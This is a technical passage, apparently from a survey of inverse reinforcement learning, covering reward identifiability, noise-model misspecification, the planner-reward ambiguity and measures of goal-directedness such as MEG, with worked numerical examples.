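*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. For n states, exactly 2n − 1 of the equations for the soft values must be independent, which leaves only the added constant undetermined. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, all had the required 35 independent equations. The count can be wrong if the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities, since tiny errors can make dependent equations look independent, so the paper also gives a margin that the estimates must clear.

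Sometimes the reward can't be identified from any number of environments. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A higher reward on sunny days would not change what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can never be identified when the state includes such a variable, even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments.

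Predicting an agent's behaviour in a new environment does not require fully identifying its reward. In a simulated grid where a random wind pushed the agent, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward from any number of agents. But after observing four agents in different wind conditions, they inferred a reward that gave the correct policy for new wind conditions. They also modelled a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity varied randomly. Observations from two environments did not determine the firm's reward, but it became exactly identifiable once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, existing capital and investment.

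How different the environments are also matters. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarantees that a reward inferred from two agents works under any transition probabilities, provided that the agents' environments were different enough. With a single agent, the guarantee covers only small changes in the transition probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures transferability by the most that a policy based on the inferred reward could lose under the true reward in any of a set of environments.

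These results are hard to apply to a trained network because they assume that the agent is soft-optimal in every environment. If someone swaps the levers' effects after training and the network cannot detect the change, it will keep pulling green 80% of the time, whatever reward it was trained on. The observer would wrongly conclude that its reward depends only on which lever it pulls. Retraining the network on its original reward in the new building could solve this, but anyone able to do that already knows the reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single agent that adapts as its environment changes, which for a network would mean one that can learn about the change from its inputs.

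### Learning from limited data

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) infer a reward from N steps of behaviour. They first estimate the policy, then choose, from the rewards consistent with it, the one with the smallest average square over the situations the agent visits. If a fixed number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error falls roughly as 1/N. If the policy is known only to vary smoothly with a d-dimensional state, the squared error falls roughly as N^(−2m/(d + 2m)), where m measures the smoothness, and they prove a lower bound with the same exponent. With m = 2, halving the squared error takes about 3 times as much data in 2 dimensions and 64 times as much in 20.

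The error in these results is the distance from the reward the method selects, which may not be the true reward. In the building, the method would return a reward in which green is worth 0.77 more than red and the warm room 0.69 more than the cold one, whichever of the three rewards in the table is correct. Belomestny and colleagues state that their method selects a representative reward but does not remove the ambiguity.

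Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that every change in the weights would change the agent's behaviour. The squared error in the estimated weights then falls as 1/n, where n is the number of complete trajectories. If no reward of this form explains the agent's behaviour exactly, the estimated weights approach those that fit it best.

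Sampling error is less of a problem for an observer who can read a network's probabilities directly from its softmax layer. But the reward remains ambiguous, because even unlimited data would not determine it.

### Strength of preference and precision of choice

So far the observer has known β. If β is unknown, the policy determines only the product of β and the reward. Doubling every reward and halving β doubles all the soft values, so β times each value stays the same, and so do the action probabilities. Suppose the agent cares only about the room and chooses green 80% of the time. It could have a strong preference and choose imprecisely, with the warm room worth 1.54 more per step and β = 1, or have a weaker preference and choose more precisely, with the warm room worth 0.154 more per step and β = 10.

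Observing more environments or discount factors does not help, because the same rescaling works in all of them.

An observer can use a known payment to measure β, but only in units of that payment. Suppose the observer adds a reward of 1 for pulling the green lever. If the agent values the payment at exactly 1, the log-odds of green rise by β, so its probability goes from 80% to 92% if β = 1 and to only 82% if β = 0.1. But an agent that values the payment at 2 and has half the β would respond identically. The observer can also express other preferences in units of the payment, for example by finding how large a payment changes the odds as much as a warmer room does.

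Even the sign of the inferred reward depends on assuming that β is positive, because an agent that favours worse actions could produce the same policy with the opposite reward.

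## Errors in the inferred goal when the noise model is wrong

An ε-greedy agent usually takes its best action but picks at random with probability ε. With three actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the best action with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033. An observer who mistakes it for a softmax agent calculates log(0.933/0.033) = 3.33 and concludes that the other two actions are each worth 3.33/β less than the best. But the true values might be 3, 2 and 0, or 3, 2.99 and −1000. The observer has identified the best action correctly, but for a given β the inferred gap depends only on ε and the number of actions.

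An observer cannot detect a wrong noise model from the fit, because softmax can reproduce any set of nonzero probabilities exactly. Some wrong assumptions about noise do little harm, but others change the inferred goal.

### From a wrong scale to a wrong goal

The mildest error is a wrong constant β. This error only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out. The scale matters only if the observer weighs the reward against something else, such as another agent's reward.

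The error is worse if β varies between states. A chess player with plenty of time might have β = 3 and pick the better of two moves 95% of the time when their values differ by 1. When short of time, the same player might have β = 0.5 and pick the better move 88% of the time when the values differ by 4. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers gaps of 3 and 2, so the less important decision appears to matter more. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a model in which β depends on the state. This is more realistic, but the observer can infer only the product of β and the gap in value from a single decision. The observer still needs other evidence, such as the time on the player's clock, to tell whether the player chose carefully or had a strong preference.

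Information missing from the record can make good decisions look noisy. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to every patient except those allergic to it, and the records don't mention allergies. If 30% of patients are allergic, the doctor seems to treat identical patients differently. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that the doctor values giving the drug only 0.85 more than withholding it. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by looking for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

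The observer may also be wrong about what the agent's options are. If an agent applies softmax to ten paraphrases separately and the observer counts them as one action, the observer overestimates that action's value by ln(10)/β, or about 2.3/β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues which found that assuming the wrong set of options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inference.

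In the softmax model, errors are independent, so a mistake the agent repeats looks like a preference. For example, a short-sighted agent that always takes a small prize now over a large one later appears not to want the large one. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), modelling agents with other kinds of irrationality as Boltzmann-rational made the inferred rewards much less accurate. However, a model with the right kind of irrationality and the wrong parameter often did much better than the Boltzmann model. An observer who knows that an agent is short-sighted may therefore not need to know exactly how short-sighted it is.

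### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a three-state environment to explain why the discount factor γ matters so much. An agent can go straight to its destination, for a reward of 0 in this version, or stop at a station first. If the agent gets reward x for going to the station and y for leaving it on the next step, the stop is worth x + γy, and the agent's choices reveal only this total.

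Suppose the stop is worth x + γy, where γ = 0.9, and this value is 1. An observer who knows γ can't tell x = −8 and y = 10 from x = 10 and y = −10, because both make the stop worth 1. An observer who thinks γ is 0.7 will look for rewards with x + 0.7y = 1, and might settle on x = 8 and y = −10. At the agent's real discount factor, those rewards make the stop worth −1, so the inferred reward gives a negative value to a choice the agent prefers.

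A smaller error in γ can cause equally bad mistakes, but only with larger rewards. If the observer assumes γ = 0.89, the stop gets a negative value only when y is below −100. A slightly wrong discount factor is therefore a problem mainly when the inference method allows large rewards that nearly cancel between steps.

A mistake about what actions do can reverse the inferred goal in a similar way. In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work similarly. Compare two reward functions:

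| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so an agent behaves the same way with either. An observer who thinks the floor is not slippery will infer that moving straight right is good, but under the second reward it is bad.

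The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. If an agent wants to be in the warm room but has mixed up the two levers, it will keep ending up in the cold room. An observer who assumes the agent knows what the levers do will infer that it likes the cold.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate, using two criteria. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The table assumes that the observer knows the discount factor and the environment:

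| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict maximising | None | None |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions have the highest | Only a wrong β |
| Soft-optimal choice | A wrong β, and others that are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong β |

The second row uses the Q-values of an optimal policy, so the agent may make mistakes now but evaluates each action as if it will make none later. If the best actions have the highest probabilities, the observer also infers the highest values for them, even if it gets the gaps between values wrong. The ε-greedy agent and the chess player both meet this condition, but the observer infers the wrong gaps for both, so it could not advise the ε-greedy agent on what to do if its best action became unavailable.

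Soft-optimal choice does not have the same guarantee. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 chooses between a corridor with one action and a room with 20 equally good actions, each better than the corridor's. It enters the room 95% of the time and then picks an action at random, so it takes each path through the room with probability 4.75% and the corridor with probability 5%. An observer who assumes that the agent is soft-optimal will conclude that the corridor has a slightly higher reward than any path through the room.

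None of the three models guarantees that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Prior knowledge of the reward can sometimes help. For example, if the observer knows that only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are optimal.

### How large the error can be

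The 2022 criteria treat a slightly wrong ranking the same as a reversed one. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between two rewards. They first replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes. They then scale both to length 1 and halve the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. A small distance also limits how much an agent could lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other.

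We can apply this measure to an ε-greedy agent that faces the same three actions at every step. If the true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, an observer who assumes a softmax policy infers rewards at a distance of 0.35 from them. If the true rewards are 3, 2.99 and 0, the distance rises to 0.50, although the observer still identifies the best action correctly.

A tiny error in the observed probabilities can also reverse the ranking. At β = 1, an agent choosing between rewards of 0.01 and 0 picks the first option 50.25% of the time, and would pick it 49.75% of the time if the rewards were swapped. An error of half a percentage point therefore produces the maximum distance of 1. Requiring all rewards to be large doesn't solve this, because a constant or potential shaping can make up most of a reward's size without affecting behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which the policy varies continuously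 with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy may be slightly wrong.

They also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee of less than 0.5 if the agent's actions affect the next state. So does any error in the transition probabilities. In their 2022 paper, they had expected nearly correct values to give a nearly correct ranking.

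These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. In the station example, a small error in γ was harmless unless the rewards were very large and nearly cancelled. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour, and support this with experiments on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that these results assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely the case, and measure error by straight-line distance, which can be small between rewards with opposite rankings. Better models of behaviour may well improve inference in ordinary cases, but without further assumptions about the reward we can't be sure they have done so in a particular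 case.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also depends on such an assumption. It allows the agent to be slightly mistaken about its objective, as long as some reward close to the true one explains its behaviour exactly. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the agent does. This covers a wrong β and a small misunderstanding of the task, but it doesn't help an observer who can't tell whether a reward that explains the behaviour exactly is close to the true one.

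### Separating the planner from the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's reward from its noise and biases, and that an observer therefore can't avoid these errors just by inferring them all together from behaviour. They call whatever turns a reward into a policy a planner, which for a softmax agent is the softmax formula with its β.

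The simplest ambiguity comes from reversing the signs of both β and the reward, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 fit an agent with β = 1 and rewards of 3, 2 and 0 as well as they fit one with β = −1 and rewards of −3, −2 and 0. The second agent most often chooses the action with the lowest reward. More generally, any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

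Observing the agent in more environments does not help, although it often resolves the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known. The agent with both signs reversed behaves exactly like the original in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how large a loss this ambiguity could cause. If a machine tries to act on the agent's behalf, then whatever policy it follows, some possible reward would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

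The obvious reply is that an agent which reliably does what it hates is a needlessly complicated explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any program that contains the right planner and reward can also compute the policy, by applying one to the other. With a few extra lines, it can then produce any of three degenerate explanations:

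- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces this policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does, and maximises its immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever it does, and minimises its immediate reward.

All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so complexity barely distinguishes the right reward from its opposite.

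Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the right explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so the policy alone doesn't settle these details. The conjecture may not apply to an artificial agent with a short reward function and a short planning program, but the right explanation would then be only about as simple as the degenerate ones.

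The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be learned from observation. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One of the weakest is that β is positive, which rules out explaining the same behaviour by flipping the signs of both β and the reward. For a trained network, there may also be evidence besides its behaviour. A designer who knows that training selected for a certain reward has a reason to reject the opposite one, although the network may not pursue the reward it was trained on.

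Other researchers build known human biases, such as risk aversion, into the planner, or try to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward in two separate steps, but found significant practical difficulties with this approach.

### Habits

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) propose a planner that allows for consistent mistakes. The agent makes one noisy choice of a whole policy and then follows it, rather than making a new noisy choice each time it acts, as in the standard model. The probability of a policy is proportional to its starting weight times exp(β × the policy's expected total reward). In their experiments, the starting weights favour policies that are nearly deterministic in each state.

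Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the difference between softmax and their model with a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Suppose B is worth 2 more than A and β = 1. Softmax predicts A with probability 0.12 every day, whatever the person did before. If we treat each walk as a one-step decision and use their starting weights, their model predicts A with probability 0.20 on the first day, 0.71 after one day of A and 0.93 after four.

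The new model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, standard Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a network trained to imitate people in the same kitchens, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. Artificial partners trained with the new model also worked better with a simulated human than those trained with the Boltzmann model.

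The reward was known in these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work. The route example suggests how much the policy model could change that inference. Suppose an observer knows that one route is worth 2 more than the other, but not which one. Under softmax, four days of choosing A are four independent pieces of evidence, and together they favour A being the better route by about 3,000 to 1. Under the policy model, they favour it by only about 6 to 1. Even an endless run of A would not raise this above 7.4 to 1, which is how strongly a single choice favours A under softmax.

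A trained network is a single policy, so running it a thousand times in the same situation only measures its action probabilities more precisely. If its mistakes are consistent, the repetitions add little evidence about its goal.

### Agents that are still learning

The models so far also assume that the agent's policy doesn't change during observation. If the agent is still learning, its early exploration can look like weak preference. Suppose an agent with action values of 3, 2 and 0 chooses uniformly at random for 100 steps, then follows the softmax rule with β = 1 for 900 more. An observer who fits that rule to all 1,000 choices will infer, on average, a gap of about 2.33 between the best and worst actions instead of 3. After 100,000 choices, the early ones have little effect and the inferred gap is 2.99.

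*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner. Each learner sees its rewards, but the observer sees only its actions.

The first kind is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. The observer can learn which action such an agent prefers by predicting that it likes its most recent action best. If there is only one state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this prediction loses at most 1 more than the learner does over the whole period. But no method can reliably recover the full reward. An agent that always takes the first action might value all actions equally or only the first, and the observer could not distinguish these cases by watching for longer.

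The second kind of learner applies softmax with a fixed β to its current value estimates, which approach the true values over time. The observer can recover the difference between two actions' values by dividing the difference in their log frequencies by β. If the learner's total estimation error after t steps grows no faster than the square root of t, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so its average error per step approaches zero.

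The bound is loose when some actions are rare, because it is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. For three actions with values 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the sampling-error part of the bound is still about 3 after 10,000 choices (at 95% confidence), as large as the whole range of values. The actual error would usually be far smaller.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method requires the observer to know β, and when there are many states it recovers the action values but not the underlying reward. They also point out that their softmax learner must eventually estimate its values perfectly, which people do not do.

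When training keeps raising a network's logit for the best action, as it can for a softmax over learned preferences, the network comes to resemble a no-regret learner. An observer could then infer from its choices which action it favours, but not how much worse the others are.

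## Measuring how strongly a policy is directed at a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward for a network with random weights, so finding a reward does not show that the network has a goal. A more basic question is how much better we can predict a network's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

This way of thinking about goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The main alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

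*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Physics explains a falling stone's motion better than a desire to reach the ground, which does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. For a computer that plays Go well, a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas the goal of winning is easy to state.

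### From prediction to a score

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To compute it for a given policy and utility function:

1. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could attain in the environment.
2. For each level, take the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain it.
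3. From these, choose the one that best predicts the observed policy, meaning the one that gives its actions the highest average log-probability.
4. Subtract the average log-probability that uniform guessing would give them.

The second step uses Jaynes's reasoning: the highest-entropy policy assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. Including every level of expected utility means that an agent can count as goal-directed without being competent. In a Markov decision process, the policies from the second step are the soft-optimal ones, with a different β for each level. The score is therefore

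MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

where π_β is the soft-optimal policy, the sum runs over the agent's decisions and the average is over what happens when the agent follows π.

Suppose a mouse knows whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.6. The soft-optimal policy with the same expected utility also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its log-odds of doing so are 2β = ln 4, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log-probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with −0.69 for uniform guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is best predicted with β = ∞ and scores 0.69 nats.

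We can read these scores as the strength of evidence that a mouse is pursuing cheese rather than moving at random. Each choice by the first mouse typically multiplies the odds that it is pursuing cheese by e^0.19 ≈ 1.21, so after 24 trials the odds have grown by a factor of about 100. Each choice by the perfect mouse doubles the odds, so they grow by a factor of more than 100 in seven trials.

For a known utility function, the score depends on the policy only through its expected utility. This is because log π_β(a|s) equals β times the soft Q-value minus the soft value of the state. Summing this along a path and averaging over paths cancels every soft value except the one at the start, which leaves β times the policy's expected utility, minus a quantity that is the same for every policy.

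A policy that chooses actions worth 3, 2 and 0 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an expected value of 2.5. A softmax policy has the same expected value when β ≈ 0.75, and the first policy's MEG is 0.27. Its KL divergence from uniform choice is 0.30, so pursuit of these values accounts for most of its departure from chance. An agent that takes the first action with probability 5/6 and the third with probability 1/6 also has an expected value of 2.5, so its MEG is also 0.27. This agent never takes the second-best action, which is odd for a noisy maximiser, but this does not affect its MEG.

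### Why failing consistently scores as high as succeeding

A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative, and β = −ln 2 gives exactly this probability. If a utility function has a unique maximising policy and a unique minimising policy, both get the highest possible score.

MacDermott and colleagues defend scoring consistent failure as highly as consistent success because MEG measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident. A mouse that misses the cheese every time is as unlikely to be moving at random as one that always finds it. For anyone who dislikes this result, they suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than uniform choice. Neither version solves Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-reversal problem, because neither distinguishes a mouse that hates cheese from one that likes it and always errs.

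### Computing it

The algorithm for a known utility function starts with a guess for β. At each step, it runs soft value iteration to find the soft-optimal policy for the current β, then compares that policy's expected utility with the observed policy's. It raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers it if the observed policy does worse, because the difference in expected utility is the gradient of the predictive score with respect to β.

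For the 80% mouse, suppose we start at β = 0 and add the full difference each time. The model policy has an expected utility of 0, so the first step raises β by 0.6. At β = 0.6 the model's expected utility is 0.54, so the next step raises β to 0.66. The step after that raises it to 0.68, and β approaches 0.69 as the steps continue. The score is a concave function of β, so the method cannot get stuck at a false maximum. For a perfect mouse, β grows forever while the score approaches 0.69.

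An observer often has no particular utility function in mind. For this case, MacDermott and colleagues define the score as the highest MEG for any utility function in a chosen class, such as all functions of whether the mouse gets the cheese. That class effectively contains only three functions, because the mouse can prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it or be indifferent. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives a lower bound on the true score. A low result might mean either that the policy is not goal-directed or that the search failed to find its goal.

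### Scale, limits and intermediate goals

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG does not change when the utility function is multiplied by a nonzero number or has a constant added to it, since β adjusts to offset any change of scale. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would look more goal-directed only because the units had changed.

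The score is never negative, because β = 0 gives uniform guessing, which scores zero. It is at most the sum, over all decisions, of the log of the number of actions. Ten decisions with four actions each allow a score of up to 13.9, while the mouse's single choice allows only 0.69. Scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

If the agent's decisions cannot affect the variables that determine utility, the score is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the one with the highest entropy chooses uniformly at random. For example, no behaviour counts as directed at tomorrow's weather, because the agent cannot affect it.

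Another result concerns goals that serve further goals. If a robot collects coins to buy tea, and its decisions affect how much tea it gets only through the number of coins, then its score for coins is at least as high as its score for tea. The proof assigns each number of coins the average utility of the tea it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility in coins as in tea, so any prediction based on tea can also be made from coins alone. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we need not look far into the future to find evidence of goal-directedness. But for the same reason, a high score for coins does not show that the robot wants coins for their own sake.

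The result requires the intermediate variables to carry all of the influence. The mouse's final position does not meet this condition, because whether the mouse gets the cheese also depends on where the cheese was. A perfect mouse ends up on the left and on the right equally often, so its score for position alone is zero, although its score for getting the cheese is 0.69.

### Walking near a cliff

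MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up. The goal gives a reward of 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

One experiment used ε-greedy policies, which become more random as ε rises. The middle column gives MEG for the environment's own reward, and the last column gives the highest score that the search found for any utility function of the agent's position:

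| ε | Known reward | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four:

| Goal squares | Known reward | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
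| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is deliberately pursuing the goal. The known-reward score falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly when a fourth is added. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's path better than the true reward does, so the higher-scoring function describes a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimised for.

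With one goal square, the neural network search found a utility function that scores 34.3. The true reward, which is itself a function of position, scores 37.8, so the search did not find the best utility function and its result is only a lower bound.

The tables show that the optimal policy with one goal square has a MEG of 37.8 for the known reward, but an ε-greedy policy that acts randomly a tenth of the time has a MEG of only 2.4. MEG for a known reward depends only on expected utility, so the drop must come from lost reward, and random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of it. A soft-optimal agent avoids the most damaging errors first, so one that earned as little as the ε-greedy agent could be choosing almost at random elsewhere.

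### Agents, devices and the noise model

Orseau and colleagues use ε-greedy errors instead, and ask whether a system's behaviour is better explained by treating it as an agent pursuing some goal or as a device that reacts mechanically to its inputs. Both explanations start with a probability of 1/2, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities according to how well each explanation predicts the behaviour.

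In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent explanation says that it wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best action with probability 1 − ε. The device explanation says that its next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, again with some errors. Each explanation averages over all its versions, including all levels of error. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of the observed moves, so a lower number means a better prediction:

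| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of 6.9 in the third row means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In the fifth row, the agent explanation allows the goal to change along the way. With a fixed goal, its figure is 92.1 and the triangle looks like a device.

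MEG compares a goal only with uniform guessing, so a simple reflex, such as the triangle's wall-following, can score highly if some utility function happens to fit its path. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a list of reflexes, but their method leaves out uniform guessing. It classes random movement as a device with probability 0.92, although uniform guessing would have a figure of 138.6, better than either the agent or the device explanation.

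Results like these depend on the list of goals and reflexes. Orseau and colleagues also consider a version that includes every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. But a short program can turn any description of an agent into a device that behaves identically, so the agent explanation can never beat the device explanation by more than a fixed amount. Penalising devices for computation time weakens this effect, but it can also make everything look like an agent if the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time it spends planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated utility functions to compensate.

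The choice of noise model also matters by itself. Suppose we keep MEG's definition but replace the soft-optimal policies with ε-greedy ones, in the form that Orseau and colleagues use. For a single choice among three actions, the scores are:

| Action probabilities | Action values | Softmax errors (MEG) | ε-greedy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.933, 0.033, 0.033 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.933, 0.033, 0.033 | 3, 2, −1000 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
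| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3, 2.99, 0 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The behaviour is the same in the first two rows, but MEG falls sharply when the worst action becomes disastrous, because a softmax agent that took it 3% of the time would have to be nearly indifferent between the other two. The ε-greedy score does not change because it counts errors regardless of how bad they are. In the last row, the agent never makes a serious mistake but often takes an action that is 0.01 worse than the best one. This hardly lowers MEG, whereas half of the agent's choices count as errors under the ε-greedy model.

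Neither model is right for every system. If engineers run a network with ε-greedy exploration, MEG would understate how strongly the underlying policy pursues its reward, as it seems to in CliffWorld. The ε-greedy score would be too low for a system that makes small errors often and large ones rarely.

### What the score depends on

The observer has to decide which variables the goal could be about. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions includes one that rewards exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. They avoid the problem by choosing variables other than the actions, such as the states of the environment. But the score may be misleadingly low if the agent pursues something the observer did not think to measure.

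Excluding actions does not guarantee the right goal either. In the building with two levers, the agent that pulls the green lever 80% of the time scores about 0.19 per choice for the goal of being in the warm room, even if it cares only about the lever's colour. Knowing how a network was trained might help an observer choose which utility functions to test. A theory that predicted an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

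MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations that the policy reaches. Two policies that differ in a single early action may then stay in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A score also does not indicate what a policy would do if the environment changed.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) instead define an agent as a system that adapts when the mechanisms of its environment change. A mouse that goes right out of habit, and keeps doing so after someone moves the cheese, would fail this test. However, the test gives only a yes or no, and somebody must first label which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues show that a mouse counts as an agent with those labels but not without them. They suggest computing MEG after deliberate changes to the environment, but leave this to future work.

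The algorithms also require the ability to run other policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. Soft value iteration covers every state, which is easy with 40 squares but infeasible with the possible states of a conversation. Sampling can replace it, but the result is then only approximately a lower bound. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and acknowledge that larger problems may be intractable.

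### Objections and later measures

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other way of looking for it, and another in a maze where every path ends in the same black hole. These cases are weaker objections than they seem, because all policies have the same expected utility in both. MEG is therefore zero whatever the mouse does, and we can read this as an absence of evidence.

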